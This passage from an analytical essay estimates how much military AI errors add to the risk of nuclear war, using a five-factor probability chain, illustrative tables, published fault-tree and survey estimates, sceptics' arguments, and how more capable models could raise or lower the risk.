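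Governments would be tempted to keep quiet about errors that their rivals hadn't noticed. An agreement could reduce the temptation by covering only incidents in which forces had moved or raised their alert level, since the other side might well see those anyway. It would also have to specify who received the reports. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch apparently never reached the Russian radar crew.

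## How large the added risk may be

Reviews, barriers and incident notices take money and political effort, so it would help to know how much risk they could remove. Nobody can measure this directly, because no AI error has led to nuclear war and governments keep most close calls secret. A rough calculation can still show what the answer depends on.

The size of the added risk also depends on what counts as a "catastrophe". Limited nuclear use could mean exploding one weapon over the sea as a warning, or firing a few at military targets. A large-scale nuclear war, which forecasters often define as one that kills at least 10 million people, would probably involve attacks on cities. Human extinction would require the survivors to die as well. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) warns that a war using much of the American and Russian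 arsenals could severely cut food production for years, and that even extinction is possible. Most of the ways a nuclear weapon might be used would be far less destructive than such a war.

### A chain of five factors

An AI error can lead to nuclear use only if several things happen in turn. Multiplying their probabilities gives the yearly risk:

R = c × e × r × a × n

Here c is the number of crises per year between nuclear-armed states, and e is the chance that AI produces a serious false input during a crisis, such as a report of missile launchers that do not exist. r is the chance that this input passes review, a is the chance that it then causes military action, and n is the chance that the action leads to nuclear use. The values below are illustrations, not estimates.

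| Factor | Low value | High value | Effect of changing only this factor from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises per year (c) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 times the risk |
| Serious false input from AI (e) | 10% | 90% | 9 times |
| Passes review (r) | 5% | 50% | 10 times |
| Causes military action (a) | 5% | 50% | 10 times |
| Leads to nuclear use (n) | 0.01% | 5% | 500 times |
| Yearly risk (R) | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 180 | 4.5 million times |

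Barrett and colleagues assumed between zero and three US–Russian crises in 50 years. The table uses higher numbers because it also covers other rivals, such as India and Pakistan. In experiments, cadets and pathologists accepted 8 to 10 percent of AI errors, and the table's values for review lie on either side of that range. The other values are guesses, and all five factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

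The last factor affects the result most because it is by far the most uncertain. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts and skilled forecasters estimated how hypothetical crises, each starting with 25 deaths, might escalate. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by a factor of 10^20. Such gaps can arise from smaller disagreements about each step. If each of five steps has a 10 percent chance of leading to the next, the total chance is 1 in 100,000. At 1 percent per step, it is 1 in 10 billion.

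The true value of n also depends heavily on the situation. The Carnegie Endowment cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that US intelligence in 2022 put the chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Mistakenly boarding a cargo ship would carry a far smaller risk.

Halving any of the five factors halves the risk, so a government should start with whichever is easiest to halve, which may not be the most uncertain one. Participants in Carnegie's workshops often struggled to think of practical ways to stop escalation once it had neared its highest levels. The study suggests paying more attention to nuclear alerts early in a crisis. The participants' estimates implied a 40 to 45 percent chance that, if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, it would do so before 100 people had died.

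### Why the factors rise together

A severe crisis can raise all of the factors at once, so multiplying their average values, as if they were independent, can understate the risk. In such a crisis, models face unfamiliar data, staff have less time to check reports, and leaders are more willing to believe the worst. The rival's leaders are frightened too, so they are more likely to react strongly to any military move.

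Suppose nine crises in ten are mild and the rest are severe. In a mild crisis, a false report has a 10 percent chance of passing review. If it passes, it has a 10 percent chance of causing military action, which has a 0.1 percent chance of leading to nuclear use. In a severe crisis, these chances are 50, 50 and 2 percent. Multiplying the average chances (14, 14 and 0.29 percent) gives a risk of about 1 in 18,000 for each false report. Calculating the risk for each kind of crisis and then averaging gives about 1 in 2,000, nine times as high.

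Barrett and colleagues build some of this into their model of false alarms. They assume that in calm times each country would want evidence from both satellites and radar before considering a launch, but that in a crisis one kind of sensor might be enough.

Danger can also make people more careful. AI Frontiers points out that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban Missile Crisis and later dropped them. But they had days to reconsider, and faster conventional attacks could take that time away.

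### Published estimates of nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to cause a disaster, with a probability for each event. In their model, a false alarm has to look serious enough to reach the leaders of the United States or Russia, who then have to order a launch. They ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median risk of such a launch was 0.9 percent a year and the mean was 2 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 percent.

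These figures are probably too high. Barrett and colleagues had no case of a leader launching on a false alarm, so they began by treating every probability of a launch from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusted for alarms that had not led to one. With this method, the average estimate would still be 20 percent after three alarms without a launch. They acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably overestimates, but add that the model omits many other ways the system could fail. History is a weak test of the result. The chance of getting through four decades without such a war would be about 5 percent at an annual risk of 7 percent, and 70 percent at an annual risk of 0.9 percent.

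Surveys offer another approach. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The paper also lists earlier surveys, including one that Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005 and a forecasting tournament from 2022. The table converts the median answers to yearly risks because the surveys covered periods of different lengths.

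| Who | Event | Probability | Approximate yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's experts | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Experts in Williams and colleagues' survey | A nuclear strike launched in the false belief of being under attack, by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Experts in the same survey | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
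| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | The same | 4% | 0.05% |

Williams and colleagues used Barrett and colleagues' definition of a mistaken strike, so those results are roughly comparable. The experts' yearly figure is about a quarter of the fault tree's median, and the superforecasters' is about a fiftieth, although the survey covered every nuclear-armed state. Such numbers are also rough, since the superforecasters gave about the same yearly risk for 10 million deaths as for about 800 million, a tenth of humanity.

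Lugar's experts were much more worried, but most of those who expected an attack thought terrorists would carry it out, a risk that has little to do with military AI. No such attack happened in the ten years they were asked about, but this is weak evidence against their forecast, since an event with a 20 percent chance usually doesn't happen.

Most forecasters do not expect one mistaken strike to become a large-scale war. If such a strike occurred by 2030, the median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey would raise the probability of 10 million deaths from 5 to about 15 percent. In about two-thirds of the answers in the Carnegie study, a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use in its own region and least likely to reach a US state. If 15 percent of the nuclear uses in the high illustration grew into large-scale wars, the risk of such a war would be about 1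 in 1,200 a year.

The risk of extinction would be lower still, but the chain does not show how much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asked separate questions about a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people, a nuclear catastrophe and extinction.

### Does any estimate isolate AI?

None of these estimates isolates the part of the risk due to AI. Barrett and colleagues took their false-alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983. *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes many ways a war could start but doesn't estimate the total probability.

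Williams and colleagues come closest to estimating the added risk, because they asked how much a policy of assessing AI risks would reduce the chance of 10 million deaths by 2045. The median expert estimated a relative reduction of 20 percent, and the median superforecaster 7 percent. The median absolute reductions were 0.5 and 0.04 percentage points. Spread over 21 years, that is about 1 in 4,000 a year for the experts and 1 in 50,000 for the superforecasters.

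These numbers measure what one policy might achieve, not AI's share of the risk. An assessment would probably remove only part of the danger from AI, so AI's share could be larger. It could also be smaller if respondents were partly crediting the cooperation between governments that the policy would need. The experts gave the same 20 percent figure for fail-safe reviews, which might well catch some of the same problems. The survey took place in 2024, before the Pentagon gave chatbots to most of its staff, and its forecasts run to 2045, so they include AI that doesn't exist yet.

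### Why sceptics expect little added danger

AI is far from having launch authority, which gives sceptics one reason to doubt that it adds much risk. In his AI Frontiers article, the defence analyst Peter Singer argues that political leaders would neither let a machine decide for them nor blindly follow its advice. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Nuclear weapons are also mostly meant for large targets that planners choose in advance, so AI is less useful for nuclear strikes than in a fast conventional war.

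An AI error would therefore have to mislead several people who have strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war. No leader has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, despite false alarms, the Cuban Missile Crisis and fighting between India and Pakistan. In Williams and colleagues' survey, the median participant would not change their forecast of catastrophe even if missile submarines became easier to detect, which gives some support to confidence in deterrence.

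AI can also prevent mistakes, and the chain leaves this out:

added risk = risk from AI's errors − risk from human errors that AI prevents

If AI introduced three serious false reports a year but caught five equally dangerous ones that people would have missed, the risk would fall. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay adds that refusing to use AI for analysis is a risk too, because planners would have to rely on a few historical crises and small wargames.

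Keay ran hundreds of simulated crises with language models. Nuclear use typically came when a side was about to lose a regional war, and it usually remained limited. Exercises with people led to similar conclusions, which makes the result more credible. But Keay gave the models military doctrine and past cases, so they may partly have repeated what experts already believed.

The argument about launch authority is convincing, but it doesn't cover false information that reaches a leader through people. Singer agrees that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, because it fuels an arms race, causes miscalculation and shortens the time to decide. The historical record is reassuring, but almost all of it comes from before militaries used language models. The claim that AI prevents more errors than it causes may be right, but nobody has published the counts of prevented and caused errors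 that would settle it.

### What the public record may hide

Those who are more worried reply that the public record omits many near misses. Even the known cases are hard to count. In the lists that Williams and colleagues collected, the rate ranges from one close call every two years to one every 24 years, partly because the compilers did not share a definition of a close call.

CNN's account of the false report on a Chinese ship shows that an AI error can pass review and set military forces in motion, but not how often this happens. If it was the only such event in a year, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average rate would run from one in 40 years to five or six a year. That range assumes the public would have learned of any other events. If only one in ten became public, the rate would be ten times higher.

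A single case also can't show how often review fails, because nobody outside the military knows how many false reports staff stopped earlier. It is even weaker evidence about the chance of nuclear use, since the operation ended before anyone boarded the ship.

Militaries are also adopting AI faster than they can test it. Garcia warns that competition between states could push them to deploy systems before testing them enough, and that secrecy encourages each state to assume the worst about its rivals. The Pentagon's adoption of a new model in four days and its proposed cut to independent testing fit this warning. General Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that research must map the "cascading risks" AI could bring to nuclear decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That research may have little to build on. RAND, an American research organisation,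 found in a study of false alarms that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

Sceptics mostly focus on the last step, where leaders have always stopped, while people who are worried about the risk mostly focus on errors and review. Both could be right, since AI could make one route to nuclear war ten times as likely and still leave it very unlikely.

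### Does the danger depend on better AI?

The danger exists with present-day AI. With the AI of spring 2026, a false report had already led to military action against a nuclear power, and the remaining step, escalation to nuclear use, depends on people. More capable AI could raise or lower the risk.

In the chain, a more accurate model lowers e, but people trust it more, which raises r, and use it more widely, which raises e again. The table compares a current model with one that makes a tenth as many serious errors. All the numbers are invented.

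| | Current model | Better model, modest growth in use and trust | Better model, large growth in use and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted reports in a crisis | 200 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Reports with a serious error | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Errors that pass review | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Expected errors passing review per crisis | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.06 |

With modest growth, the risk from errors falls by 40 percent. With large growth, it triples. The risk falls if accuracy improves by a larger factor than the growth in use multiplied by the growth in the share of errors that pass review. In the third column, use grows tenfold and that share triples, so accuracy would have to improve more than thirtyfold to reduce the risk, but it improves only tenfold.

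Growing trust in AI can only increase the share of errors that reviewers miss up to a point. If they miss 10 percent now, that share can rise at most tenfold. Use may also level off once AI helps with nearly every report, though cheap models could greatly increase the number of reports. The risk from errors could therefore rise for some years and then fall, as long as models keep improving at the kind of work militaries give them.

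Even without making errors, better AI could also raise the risk by finding more of a rival's missiles, or lower it by exposing forged evidence.

A military can't tell from a model's test scores alone whether the second or third column of the table applies to it. It would also need to record how many AI-assisted reports its staff use in a crisis and how many of the errors in those reports they miss.
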